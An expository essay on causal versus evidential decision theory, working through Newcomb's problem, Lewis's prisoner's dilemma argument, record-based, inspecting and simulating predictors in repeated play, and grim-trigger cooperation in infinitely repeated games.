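# Repeated play and the gap between causal and evidential decision theory

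## Two decision theories and a choice made once

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are rival accounts of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. Both tell the agent to take the act with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. CDT uses probabilities that reflect only how the act would affect what happens. EDT uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent does the act, so an act can have a higher expected value because it is a sign of something good that it does not cause.

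Causal and evidential decision theory usually recommend the same act. Studying for an exam, for example, makes a student more likely to pass, so it is also evidence that she will. Philosophers therefore test the theories on unusual cases in which an act is evidence of a good outcome but does not help cause it. In the best known of these, Newcomb's problem, the agent makes the choice only once.

An agent that plays repeatedly leaves a record that a predictor or an opponent can use to form expectations about it. What an act reveals about the agent then has effects, so even an agent that cares only about effects has to consider what its acts reveal. In such games CDT and EDT often recommend the same act, though for different reasons. Their disagreement over a single choice needs to be explained first.

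### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds a thousand dollars (K), and the opaque box holds either a million dollars (M) or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box, which is called one-boxing, or take both, which is called two-boxing. Earlier, a reliable predictor examined the agent and forecast the choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put M in the opaque box, and if it forecast two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all this, and nobody can change the contents now.

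| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | M | 0 |
| Take both boxes | M + K | K |

In each column the lower entry exceeds the upper one by K, so the agent gets a thousand dollars more by taking both boxes, whatever the predictor did. This is the dominance argument (one act dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world). The opposing argument relies on the fact that the four cells are not equally likely. A one-boxer will almost certainly get M, the top left cell, and a two-boxer will almost certainly get K, the bottom right cell.

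Martin Gardner put the puzzle to readers of *Scientific American* in 1973. Nozick went through their letters for Gardner's follow-up column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The others recommended cheating or thought the story impossible or inconsistent.

### The two calculations

EDT weights each outcome by the probability of the state *given the act*. Writing $S_i$ for the possible states of the world and $u$ for the value of an outcome, the evidential value of an act $A$ is

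$$V(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\, u(A \wedge S_i).$$

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes $R$ for the probability that the predictor is right, and takes it to be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. If value is proportional to money, the formula gives

$$V(\text{one box}) = R \cdot M + (1-R)\cdot 0 = RM,$$

$$V(\text{both}) = (1-R)(M+K) + R \cdot K = (1-R)M + K.$$

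One-boxing has the higher value when $RM > (1-R)M + K$. Collecting terms, that is $(2R-1)M > K$, or

$$R > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{K}{2M} = 0.5005.$$

For EDT to recommend taking one box, the predictor therefore needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At 90% accuracy, EDT values taking one box at 900,000 dollars and taking both at 101,000. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts that people would all do so, and EDT still recommends taking one box, since the values are then 600,000 and 401,000 dollars. Shrinking the prize does not remove the conflict either. If M is only ten times K, the threshold rises to 0.55.

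CDT has several formulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives one that the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1981. Lewis divides the possibilities into hypotheses $H_i$ about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now, and weights each by its plain probability, without conditioning on the act:

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(H_i)\, u(A \wedge H_i).$$

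Two such hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. Either the opaque box holds M whatever the agent takes, or it is empty whatever the agent takes. Let the agent give the first of these probability $p$. Then

$$U(\text{one box}) = pM,$$

$$U(\text{both}) = p(M+K) + (1-p)K = pM + K.$$

In the causal calculation, the expected payoff of two-boxing is higher by exactly K for every value of $p$, regardless of $R$. An agent who knows that the predictor is excellent may well settle on a very low $p$ once it expects to two-box, but $p$ is still the same for both options. In the evidential calculation, the probability of finding M is $R$ if the agent one-boxes and $1-R$ if it two-boxes, and this difference accounts for the entire disagreement between the theories.

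*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses the same contrast in the notation of causal models. If $D$ is the decision and $U$ is now the agent's payoff, EDT maximises $E[U \mid D = d]$ and CDT maximises $E[U \mid do(D = d)]$. The operator $do$ means that something from outside sets the decision to $d$, which cuts the link between the decision and whatever disposed the agent to make it. The predictor's forecast depends on that disposition, so once the link is cut, the decision is no longer evidence about the forecast.

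### Why the dispute goes on

Defenders of one-boxing ask two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they are not rich. One-boxers nearly always leave with the million, and two-boxers nearly always leave without it. Causal theorists agree but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. They think the problem is unusual in that it rewards irrational people, and that a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have left with nothing if he had taken only that box. One of Gardner's readers, the economist William Bamberger, stated the objection more precisely. He said that the one-boxer's calculation compares the average winnings of people who choose one box with those of people who choose two, when the agent wanted to know what each option would pay him.

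Nozick argued against using conditional probabilities to make decisions with a story about a man who knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player. It would be an obvious mistake for him to choose baseball because doing so would be good evidence that T is his father, since his career doesn't affect who his father is. But Nozick recognized that anyone who uses a clear case to settle an unclear one must also explain why the second is less clear, without relying on a difference that would justify deciding the two cases differently. One-boxers can still argue that there is such a difference between the son's choice and Newcomb's problem.

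### A prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem arises wherever two similar people face a prisoner's dilemma. This makes it matter more which decision theory is right than if the problem arose only with mysterious predictors. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Lewis sets the payoffs to make the resemblance to Newcomb's problem plain. Two separated prisoners are each offered a sum K, and taking it counts as defecting. Each also receives a larger sum M if and only if the other declines K.

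| My payoff, your payoff | You decline K | You take K |
|---|---|---|
| I decline K | M, M | 0, M + K |
| I take K | M + K, 0 | K, K |

My payoffs here are the same as in the Newcomb table. I can take a thousand, and I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get the million. The only difference is that in Newcomb's problem the million depends on a prediction that I will decline the thousand, while in the dilemma it depends on you declining yours.

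Lewis closes this gap in steps. He observes that the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nor does anyone have to make or believe a prediction. The million only has to depend on some process whose outcome *could* warrant a prediction of what I do. One such process is simulation, in which someone puts a replica of me in a replica of my situation and sees whether it takes the money. Even a poor replica has some predictive power, and the most readily available one is you, the other person in the same predicament. Your choice is therefore the predictive process, and since I stand in the same relation to you, the dilemma contains two Newcomb problems.

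Even a poor replica is enough to make the two theories conflict, because the evidential threshold is so low. Lewis lets accuracy differ between the two acts, so he averages the agent's confidence in a correct prediction given that it takes K and given that it declines. He shows that the theories conflict when this average exceeds $(1+r)/2$, where $r$ is the ratio of K to M in value. With these sums, the threshold is again 0.5005. Lewis was a two-boxer, so he held that a prisoner should defect however alike the two prisoners are.

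Lewis himself notes a limit to the argument. If I think your choice is no guide to mine, the average falls to one half and I should defect under EDT as well as CDT. Such a dilemma still has the structure of a Newcomb problem, but the two theories agree about it. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues more generally that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems, and only some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoner's dilemmas. The second restriction matters for repeated play. A fellow prisoner has payoffs and can respond to how I treated him last time, whereas a predictor may have no stake in the outcome, so a result about repeated dilemmas does not carry over to repeated Newcomb problems without further argument.

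### What it means to repeat the choice

Game theorists have a vocabulary for repetition. The stage game is the single game that the players face in each round, for instance the dilemma above. A repeated game is a sequence of such rounds, in which the players can usually observe what happened earlier. To compare one stream of payoffs with another, an agent needs to know how much it values later rounds, and the discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, supplies this. A payoff one round later is worth $\delta$ times the same payoff now, so a stream $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ is worth

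$$x_0 + \delta x_1 + \delta^2 x_2 + \cdots$$

today. At $\delta = 0.9$ a million dollars in the next round is worth 900,000 now, and a thousand dollars in every round forever is worth $K/(1-\delta)$, or 10,000.

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history, so it specifies much more than a list of acts does. In two rounds of Newcomb's problem, there are four lists of acts, since the agent takes one box or two in each round. But a policy specifies the first move and also a second move for each of the four histories the agent could have seen by then (it took one box or both, and the opaque box was full or empty). That makes five binary choices and 32 policies.

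"Repeated" can describe three different situations. Often it means only that many people have each chosen once. The predictor's record usually comes from such choices. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, describe a predictor who has been right in 99% of previous cases. This kind of repetition gives the agent evidence about $R$ and lets one-boxers point out that people who took one box are rich and people who took both are poor. But no one's choice affects their own payoffs in later rounds, so CDT and EDT disagree exactly as before.

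An agent may also play many times against a predictor that ignores its earlier choices. Suppose the predictor bases every prediction on the agent's place of birth and school grades. Taking one box on Monday then has no effect on whether the opaque box is full on Tuesday. A causal reasoner therefore treats each round as the original problem again, and calculates that one-boxing for a hundred rounds loses it a hundred thousand dollars. EDT's recommendation depends on what the agent can infer from its past rounds.

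The situation changes for CDT when the predictor learns from the agent's choices. If ten rounds of one-boxing lead the predictor to expect an eleventh, the agent's earlier choices helped put the million in the eleventh box. The agent still can't affect what is in the current box, but its current choice can affect what the predictor puts in later ones.

Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, uses the difference between one play and many to explain the whole controversy. Building on Lewis, he holds that an agent should take both boxes in a single play and one box if play repeats indefinitely, and that both answers seem plausible because Nozick's description is ambiguous between the two cases. This may explain some of the one-boxing intuition, but it is weaker as a reading of Nozick. In Gardner's column, the predictor has a record of the agent's choices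 in other situations and of other people's choices in this one. Nothing there suggests that the agent has faced this choice before or will face it again.

Most statements of the problem leave this exclusion implicit. Neal states it as the last of thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. Under this condition, only the money from a single episode matters to participants. They have no motive to influence what a predictor might expect of them in a later episode, and they do not care what other participants receive or what the predictor loses. Neal adds that this probably means nobody can take part twice, and notes that the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who considered repeated play in 1977, thought it outside the spirit of the problem.

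A small change to the payoff table shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose the agent will play again. Let $W_1$ be the discounted value of all its future rounds if it takes one box today, and $W_2$ their discounted value if it takes both. For simplicity, assume that neither depends on what is in today's box.

| | Opaque box full today | Opaque box empty today |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | M + W₁ | W₁ |
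| Take both boxes | M + K + W₂ | K + W₂ |

Two-boxing now beats one-boxing by $K - (W_1 - W_2)$ in each column. Under Neal's condition the future terms drop out, and the margin is K again. The margin is also K if the predictor ignores the agent's choices, because $W_1$ and $W_2$ are then equal. But if one-boxing today raises the chance of a full box in the next round by one percentage point, that is worth 10,000 dollars before discounting, ten times what the agent gives up. The dominance argument, as it stands, assumes that the agent has no next round to consider. It remains to ask whether a causal reasoner who does have a next round will start to one-box, and for how long.

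## What the prediction is based on

For CDT, the number of rounds matters only if the current choice can affect later predictions. Whether a causal reasoner with more rounds ahead will start to one-box therefore depends on where the predictor gets its information.

A predictor could base its prediction on the agent's past choices, the agent's present state, or a simulation of the agent's reasoning. These cases have different causal diagrams, but the usual statement of Newcomb's problem does not distinguish them, because they have the same payoff table and can have the same accuracy.

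### Three predictors and their diagrams

A causal diagram has an arrow from one variable to another when the first directly affects the second. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats such a diagram as shorthand for a list of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of chance. The equations run in one direction, from causes on the right to an effect on the left, so Sjölander writes them with := instead of an equals sign. The operator $do$ replaces the equation for the act with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. CDT compares payoffs after this replacement, while EDT compares them with every equation kept in place.

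Let $C_t$ be the agent's choice in round $t$ and $F_t$ the forecast that decides what goes into the opaque box in that round. A record-based predictor uses only the agent's observed past choices:

$$F_t := f(C_1, \dots, C_{t-1}).$$

Earlier choices affect the forecast, and the forecast affects what is in the box. Today's choice does not affect today's forecast, but it can affect tomorrow's and later ones, which can give a causal reasoner a reason to one-box.

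EDT should agree with CDT about today's box if the agent remembers its past choices and knows the rule $f$. The agent can then work out what is in the box before it chooses, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. In the usual terminology, the known record screens off the act from the contents of the box. An outsider who had not seen the record would take today's choice as evidence about today's box, since the agent's choices all come from the same character and probably resemble each other.

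Knowledge of the predictor's method can have this effect even in a single play. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about an oracle, Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she is. The student takes both boxes, with her classmates' approval, and finds the opaque box empty. The story mocks two-boxers, but Neal points out that the student knew what Cassandra had asked and how philosophy students choose, so she could tell before choosing that the box was empty. Her situation was the same as if the box had been transparent, and in that case most defenders of either theory would take both.

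An inspecting predictor examines the agent's present state $S_t$, such as its character, brain or program. Leaving out chance, the equations are

$$C_t := g(S_t), \qquad F_t := f(S_t).$$

Here arrows run from the state to the choice and to the forecast, and no arrow joins the choice and the forecast directly. Sjölander's main example, the smoking lesion problem, has a similar common cause. A genetic lesion inclines people to smoke and separately raises their risk of cancer, so smokers get cancer more often even if smoking is harmless. In the inspecting diagram, deleting the equation for $C_t$ does not change the forecast, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. With the equation in place, one-boxing is evidence that the agent is in a one-boxer's state and therefore that the box is full. An agent rarely knows its own state in enough detail to screen this evidence off.

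Such knowledge would end the disagreement, but what follows from that is controversial. Neal reports an argument by the philosopher John Pollock about a predictor that relies on a gene. An agent who takes a genetic test learns which variant it has, and so what is in the box, and Pollock thinks everyone would agree that it should then take both boxes. Since this holds for either result, he concludes that an agent who has not taken the test should also take both. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, objects to this kind of argument on the grounds that the agent's act is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test, so the decisions before and after it are different problems and may have different answers. The two sides can agree about a record-based predictor without settling this, because an agent who remembers its past choices is in the same position as one who has taken the test.

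When a predictor works by inspecting the agent, repeated play matters only if the agent's choices change what the predictor inspects. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor that bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. The agent cannot influence that DNA, so he would have no causal reason to commit to one-boxing in advance, even if he could. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing against this predictor in every round.

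If the predictor instead scans the brain again before each round, today's choice can affect later predictions, because habits make the brain a partial record of the agent's past choices. Suppose that one-boxing today raises by $h$ the probability that the next scan will show a one-boxer. A causal reasoner then weighs K against roughly $\delta h M$. With a discount factor of 0.9, an $h$ of about one in nine hundred is enough to make one-boxing worthwhile.

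A simulating predictor runs a copy of the agent, like the replica that Lewis imagined, and forecasts whatever the copy does. For the original agent, this is a form of inspection, because the agent's state causes both its own choice and, through the copy, the forecast. But the copy's choice does cause the forecast, so an agent that cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy cannot tell whether its choice causes the forecast.

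David Wolpert and Gregory Benford take roughly the view that drawing the diagram would end the dispute between the theories. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), they argue that the two recommendations presuppose different Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of variables depend on one another. Neal answers that one of their readings makes the prediction independent of the choice, and so removes the predictor's skill, which is the point of the problem. Two-boxers do not need that reading, because a forecast can be correlated with a choice that does not cause it. The inspecting predictor supports Neal, because both sides can accept every arrow in its diagram and still disagree about what to do.

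### Mackie's cases

In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) considered how the predictor, whom he called the seer, could have been right about every player so far.

In some of Mackie's cases, taking both boxes makes the player lose the prize, and one-boxing is uncontroversial. The seer might always fill the closed box and then empty it through a hidden trapdoor if the player takes both. Causation might run backwards in time. Or the seer might play many rounds with the same player and learn from the choice in one round what to predict in the next. Mackie was right to group repeated play with the other two cases, but in repeated play two-boxing makes the player lose the prize in a later round rather than the current one. His reason to one-box therefore depends on how much he values later rounds, and it disappears if he knows there won't be any.

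In other cases, the choice has no effect on the box. The seer's record might be luck, and then the player should take both boxes. Or the seer might be a hypnotist, who first decides whether to fill the box and then makes the player choose accordingly. The player would do better to take both boxes, but he isn't free to.

William Talbott, in *Standard and non-standard Newcomb problems* (1987), separates predictors who really predict from those who interfere with the choice to make their predictions come true. He argues that common-cause examples, such as a gene that influences choice, are equivalent to cases of interference, and that properly qualified versions of causal and evidential decision theory do not diverge on them. This is plausible for a gene that overrides whatever the agent concludes, since there is then no decision to advise on. It is less plausible when the common cause is a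 state that includes the agent's way of reasoning, because that state produces the choice through deliberation. The two theories still diverge when an inspecting predictor reads such a state.

Mackie also considered players who can shape their own character before the seer examines it. (Simon Burgess later divided the problem into two stages at the point where the predictor has all its information.) If the seer is infallible, the player should become someone who takes only the closed box. If the seer can be fooled, the best character is one that looks like a one-boxer's but gives way at the last minute, so that the player takes both boxes. Mackie extends this advice to repeated play, where the player must seem before each new game to have reformed and to be ready to take only the closed box, and then take both again.

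Such a player would collect both prizes every time, but only if the predictor judges present character and gives past behaviour little weight. A predictor that relies on the player's record would count the times the player took both boxes and ignore any apparent reform. The player would therefore have to leave the thousand dollars in this round to get a full box from that predictor in the next.

Mackie concluded that no conceivable situation fits the whole natural specification of the paradox. Neal disagrees, because causal and evidential decision theory already conflict when the predictor is only moderately accurate. A predictor could sort people into categories and forecast whatever most people in a category have done before. Philosophy graduate students surely differ from the general population in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, so they probably also differ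 in how often they take one box. This predictor's record consists of other people's choices, so playing again gives a causal reasoner no reason to one-box.

### The copying predictor

To isolate the effect of a record, suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if the agent one-boxed in the previous round, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent knows this rule and remembers what it did.

Say the agent took both boxes last time. The opaque box is now empty, and the agent knows it. If it takes only that box, it walks away with nothing and leaves a thousand dollars on the table. But it also ensures that the next box will be full. Whatever it decides about the thousand dollars next time, it will take the opaque box, so it will be a million dollars better off in that round. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when

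$$\delta M > K, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta > \frac{K}{M} = 0.001.$$

The comparison is the same if the agent one-boxed last time. The agent chooses between M and M + K today, and one-boxing again costs K and gains $\delta M$. Two-boxing is better only if the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent today. With Mackie's smaller prize, the threshold for $\delta$ would be 0.1.

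EDT assigns one-boxing the same value as CDT does, by the same calculation. The agent already knows what is in today's box, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. Its choice is evidence about the next box, but only because it determines what goes in.

When the agent knows a round is the last, there is no later box to fill, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT does too, because the agent remembers its previous choice and so knows what the box holds. In a ten-round game where the first box is empty, a patient agent following either theory one-boxes nine times and then takes both, for a total of $9,001,000. An agent who takes both every time gets $10,000.

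Even if the agent is expected to two-box in the last round, it still has a reason to one-box in earlier rounds, because this predictor only copies the agent's previous choice. One-boxing in the ninth round fills the opaque box in the tenth, even if the agent is certain to take both boxes then. A predictor that reasons about the agent's incentives might be harder to profit from.

The agreement in the last round depends on the agent's memory. Suppose the agent has forgotten its previous choice but believes that it tends to choose the same way each time. Taking one box now is then evidence that it took one box last time, and hence that the box is full. If the tendency is strong enough, EDT recommends one-boxing in the last round, while CDT still recommends taking both. The predictor follows the same rule as before, but the theories now disagree because the agent no longer knows the record that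 the predictor used.

### Mixing the record with a reading of the present choice

Real forecasts of what people will do probably draw on more than one source, so the example can be extended to use two. In each round, with probability $q$, the predictor inspects the agent and reads the present choice perfectly. Otherwise it copies the last choice. The agent does not know which method the predictor used.

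Let $a$ be 1 if the agent one-boxed last time and 0 if it took both. The probability that today's box is full is

$$q + (1-q)a \ \text{ given one-boxing}, \qquad (1-q)a \ \text{ given two-boxing}.$$

The difference is $q$. Now let $b$ be 1 if the agent will one-box in the next round and 0 if it will not, and hold $b$ fixed whatever the agent does today. The probability that the next box is full is

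$$qb + (1-q) \ \text{ after one-boxing today}, \qquad qb \ \text{ after two-boxing today}.$$

This time the difference is $1-q$, and today's choice causes it. CDT leaves out the effect on today's probability, which is merely evidential, and compares

$$K \quad \text{with} \quad \delta(1-q)M.$$

EDT counts both differences and compares

$$K \quad \text{with} \quad qM + \delta(1-q)M.$$

Holding later play fixed is a simplification, and it matters more for EDT than for CDT. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) applies both theories to agents that act repeatedly. CDT gives the same results whether it evaluates only the next act or the whole future policy, but EDT has a different version for each. An evidential reasoner may take one-boxing today as a sign that it will one-box later. In this example, that would generally give it more reason to one-box, so the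 disagreements below would remain.

The table gives the amounts that each theory weighs against the thousand dollars, with $\delta = 0.9$ in the earlier rounds.

| Probability q of reading the present choice | CDT, more rounds to come | EDT, more rounds to come | CDT, last round | EDT, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 450,000 | 950,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| 0.99 | 9,000 | 999,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
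| 0.9995 | 450 | 999,950 | 0 | 999,500 |

While there are more rounds to come, EDT recommends one-boxing for every value of $q$. CDT does so too until $\delta(1-q)M$ falls below K, so the theories disagree only if

$$q > 1 - \frac{K}{\delta M} \approx 0.9989.$$

Even if the predictor read the agent's mind 99 times in a hundred and consulted the record only once, a causal reasoner would still find that one-boxing pays nine times what it costs. In the last round, there are no future payoffs to consider, and the theories disagree whenever $q$ exceeds 0.001. This is the evidential threshold from the single play, except that an act now changes the probability of a full box by $q$ instead of $2R-1$, where $R$ was the predictor's accuracy.

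The theories therefore agree less in the earlier rounds than their matching choices suggest. In every row, the evidential value exceeds the causal value by exactly $qM$, which comes from the part of the prediction that the public record does not explain. Repetition does not change this difference, but it adds a separate, causal reason to one-box, which is usually large enough to decide the choice alone. Someone watching the agent one-box for forty rounds could not tell which theory it follows until the last round.

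The range of $q$ over which the theories agree depends on the stakes and on the agent's patience. If M is only ten times K, the theories disagree in the earlier rounds when $q$ exceeds about 0.89. With the original sums and a very impatient agent (discount factor 0.002), they disagree when $q$ exceeds one half.

### Why a simulation can be enough in a single play

So far, a causal reasoner has one-boxed only for the sake of later rounds. If the predictor works by simulation, a causal reasoner may have a reason to one-box even in a single round. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives this as the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. People can base their choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so Aaronson infers that a reliable predictor would need a simulation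 detailed enough to be another copy of the person. Someone thinking about the boxes then cannot rule out being that copy, whose choice causally affects the contents of the real box.

Cooper and colleagues work out the sum for an agent that thinks it equally likely to be the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, one-boxing puts a million dollars in the box. If it is the original, one-boxing loses a thousand. The expected causal advantage of one-boxing is

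$$0.5 \cdot M - 0.5 \cdot K = 499{,}500.$$

If $s$ is the agent's probability of being the simulation, one-boxing is better when $sM > (1-s)K$. This holds whenever $s$ is greater than 1 in 1,001, so the agent doesn't need to think the two possibilities equally likely.

Neal gets the same causal figure and finds that it does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. The evidential advantage is $999{,}000 \cdot R$, which is nearly twice the causal figure when the predictor is nearly perfect. Under CDT, a chooser counts only what their own act causes, while under EDT they also count what the act indicates about the other chooser.

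Some predictors simulate the agent only some of the time, which raises the question of how likely the agent is to be the simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. It simulates the agent if the coin lands tails and fills the box at random if it lands heads, which makes it 75% accurate. There are therefore two choosers on tails but only one on heads. This has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a dispute about what to believe when an experiment may put someone in the same situation more than once. Halfers hold that being in the situation is no evidence about the coin, so the agent's probability of being the simulation is 1/4. Thirders give more weight to possibilities with more choosers, so the probability is 1/3. CDT recommends one-boxing on either view.

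The choice between thirding and halfing matters at very low rates of simulation. Suppose that in the last round of the mixed example the predictor reads the present choice by simulating it, still with probability $q$. Thirding then gives the agent a probability of $q/(1+q)$ of being the simulation, and CDT recommends one-boxing when $q$ exceeds 0.001, the same threshold as EDT's. Halfing gives $q/2$, and CDT's threshold is about 0.002. The predictions are no more accurate than when the predictor merely inspected the agent, but the theories now agree in the last round for every $q$ under thirding, and under halfing they disagree only when $q$ is between 0.001 and about 0.002.

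One of this argument's substantial assumptions is that the simulation has experiences the agent cannot distinguish from its own. Neal adopts a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is itself conscious. Someone who thinks the simulation would not be conscious can conclude from his own consciousness that he is the original, and should then take both boxes on causal grounds. Cooper and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, on which an agent should identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, even a prediction in someone else's mind. This extends the argument to more predictors, but the agent must then take seriously that it might be something with no experience at all, which many causal theorists will refuse to do.

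The simulation must also care what the original receives. If a simulation expects to vanish and doesn't care about the original, the contents of the box don't matter to it. The agent should then decide as if it were the original, and CDT recommends two-boxing as usual. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care, because it has almost the same thoughts as the original and never knows which of them it is.

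Neal uses the argument to defend CDT. He holds that near-perfect prediction would require simulating thought, since a choice might depend on whether some memory comes to mind or a pencil lead breaks. One-boxing is most attractive when the predictor is nearly perfect, and on his account CDT recommends it there too. When the predictor relies on statistics about categories of people, CDT recommends two-boxing, and he thinks our intuitions should agree. This weakens the intuitive case for EDT, but it won't persuade someone who would one-box against a statistical predictor that is right 90% of the time. It is also unknown whether a human brain can be measured and simulated accurately enough for near-perfect prediction.

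Cooper and colleagues also find that beliefs about being a simulation can't always make CDT agree with the policy an agent would have chosen in advance. Their methods require the behaviour of whatever depends on the agent to change continuously with the agent's probabilities of taking each action. In some cases where that behaviour jumps, no reasonable account of such beliefs makes CDT agree with the policy.

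None of this requires repetition. The simulated choice fills the box in the same episode, so a causal reasoner who accepts the argument will one-box in a single play and in the known last round of a long game. The agent in Newcomb's problem never sees the simulation's outcome. If it could, simulation would begin to resemble repeated play. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies players who may watch a simulation of their own game before they act. The simulated players may themselves have watched another simulation, and so on. The innermost simulation finishes first, and the players in the next one can see its outcome, just as players in a repeated game can see the outcome of the previous round. The paper proves that this is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with discounting, so the players can sustain the same outcomes by responding to what they have seen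 one another do.

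## Reciprocity in games with no known end

People who meet repeatedly can base their next move on how the other person has behaved. Under tit for tat, the best-known rule of this kind, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The copying predictor did much the same when it filled the box if the agent had just one-boxed and left it empty if the agent had just two-boxed.

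In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player receives the million in every round in which the partner declines the thousand. A partner who plays tit for tat therefore acts like the copying predictor, and a causal reasoner should decline the thousand whenever $\delta M > K$. This assumes that the partner plays tit for tat, but the partner has payoffs too, and must find it worthwhile both to reward cooperation and to punish defection.

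Game theorists analyze these games by looking for equilibria. A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own policy. It is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if this remains true after every possible history, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

A game without a known last round can still end. If play continues after each round with probability $\delta$, a payoff one round later is worth $\delta$ times as much in expectation. The discount factor can therefore represent the probability of another round as well as patience. At $\delta = 0.9$, such a game lasts ten rounds on average, but the players never reach a round they know is the last.

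### Grim trigger

Grim trigger is harsher than tit for tat. A player who follows it declines the thousand until the partner takes it, then takes it in every later round.

Suppose the partner follows grim trigger and nobody has defected yet. A player who always declines the thousand gets M in every round, which is worth

$$M + \delta M + \delta^2 M + \cdots = \frac{M}{1-\delta}.$$

A player who takes it gets M + K today. The partner then defects forever, and the player can do no better than take K in each remaining round, for a total of

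$$M + K + \frac{\delta K}{1-\delta}.$$

Declining is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ turns this condition into

$$M \geq M + K - \delta M, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \geq \frac{K}{M} = 0.001.$$

A one-in-a-thousand chance of another round is enough to sustain always declining the thousand. At $\delta = 0.9$, always declining is worth ten million dollars and defecting is worth 1,010,000. The threshold is the same as for the copying predictor, even though grim trigger punishes forever, because in every later round a defector loses the million but also collects the thousand, so the ratio of gain to loss does not change.

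Grim trigger is also subgame perfect. After a defection, each player expects the other to take the thousand in every round, so taking it is the best reply. Tit for tat is generally not subgame perfect. If a partner who normally plays tit for tat defects once by mistake, the rule requires the wronged player to defect in return. That gains K now but costs M in the next round, when the partner copies the retaliation. A player whose discount factor is above 0.001 would rather let the mistake pass.

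The argument for cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is entirely causal. EDT gives the same numbers if the player knows the partner's rule and remembers the history, because these facts settle what the partner will do today and the player's own act gives no further evidence about it. Below the threshold, both theories recommend taking the thousand.

### Cooperation is one equilibrium among many

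If the partner takes the thousand in every round whatever happens, declining it costs K each time and gains nothing. Permanent defection by both players is therefore also an equilibrium for every discount factor. Two causal reasoners who each expect the other to always defect will keep defecting.

There are many more equilibria between these two. Game theorists in the 1950s knew a general result about them that nobody had published, so it came to be called the folk theorem. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of experiments, gives the version for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can reach them on average through some pattern of play, and individually rational if each player gets at least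 as much as they could guarantee themselves, which here is K per round.

These conditions allow very unequal arrangements. Suppose one player declines the thousand in every round, while the other declines it only once in every hundred rounds. The first player averages 10,000 dollars a round and the second 1,000,990. Both do better than under permanent defection, so the threat of it can hold them to this arrangement if they are patient enough. The folk theorem shows that patient players can cooperate, but it is no reason to expect cooperation from a particular partner.

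A causal reasoner therefore needs a belief about the partner. Let $x$ be the probability that the partner follows grim trigger, and suppose that otherwise the partner defects in every round. If the partner does follow grim trigger, a player who does the same gains $(\delta M - K)/(1-\delta)$ compared with always defecting. If the partner always defects, the player loses K in the first round and nothing afterwards. Grim trigger has the higher expected value when

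$$x > \frac{(1-\delta)K}{\delta(M-K)}.$$

At $\delta = 0.9$ the right-hand side is about one in nine thousand, so a causal reasoner should try cooperating unless almost certain that the partner will always defect. If the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger is the better choice once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.002. Game theorists then call cooperation risk dominant.

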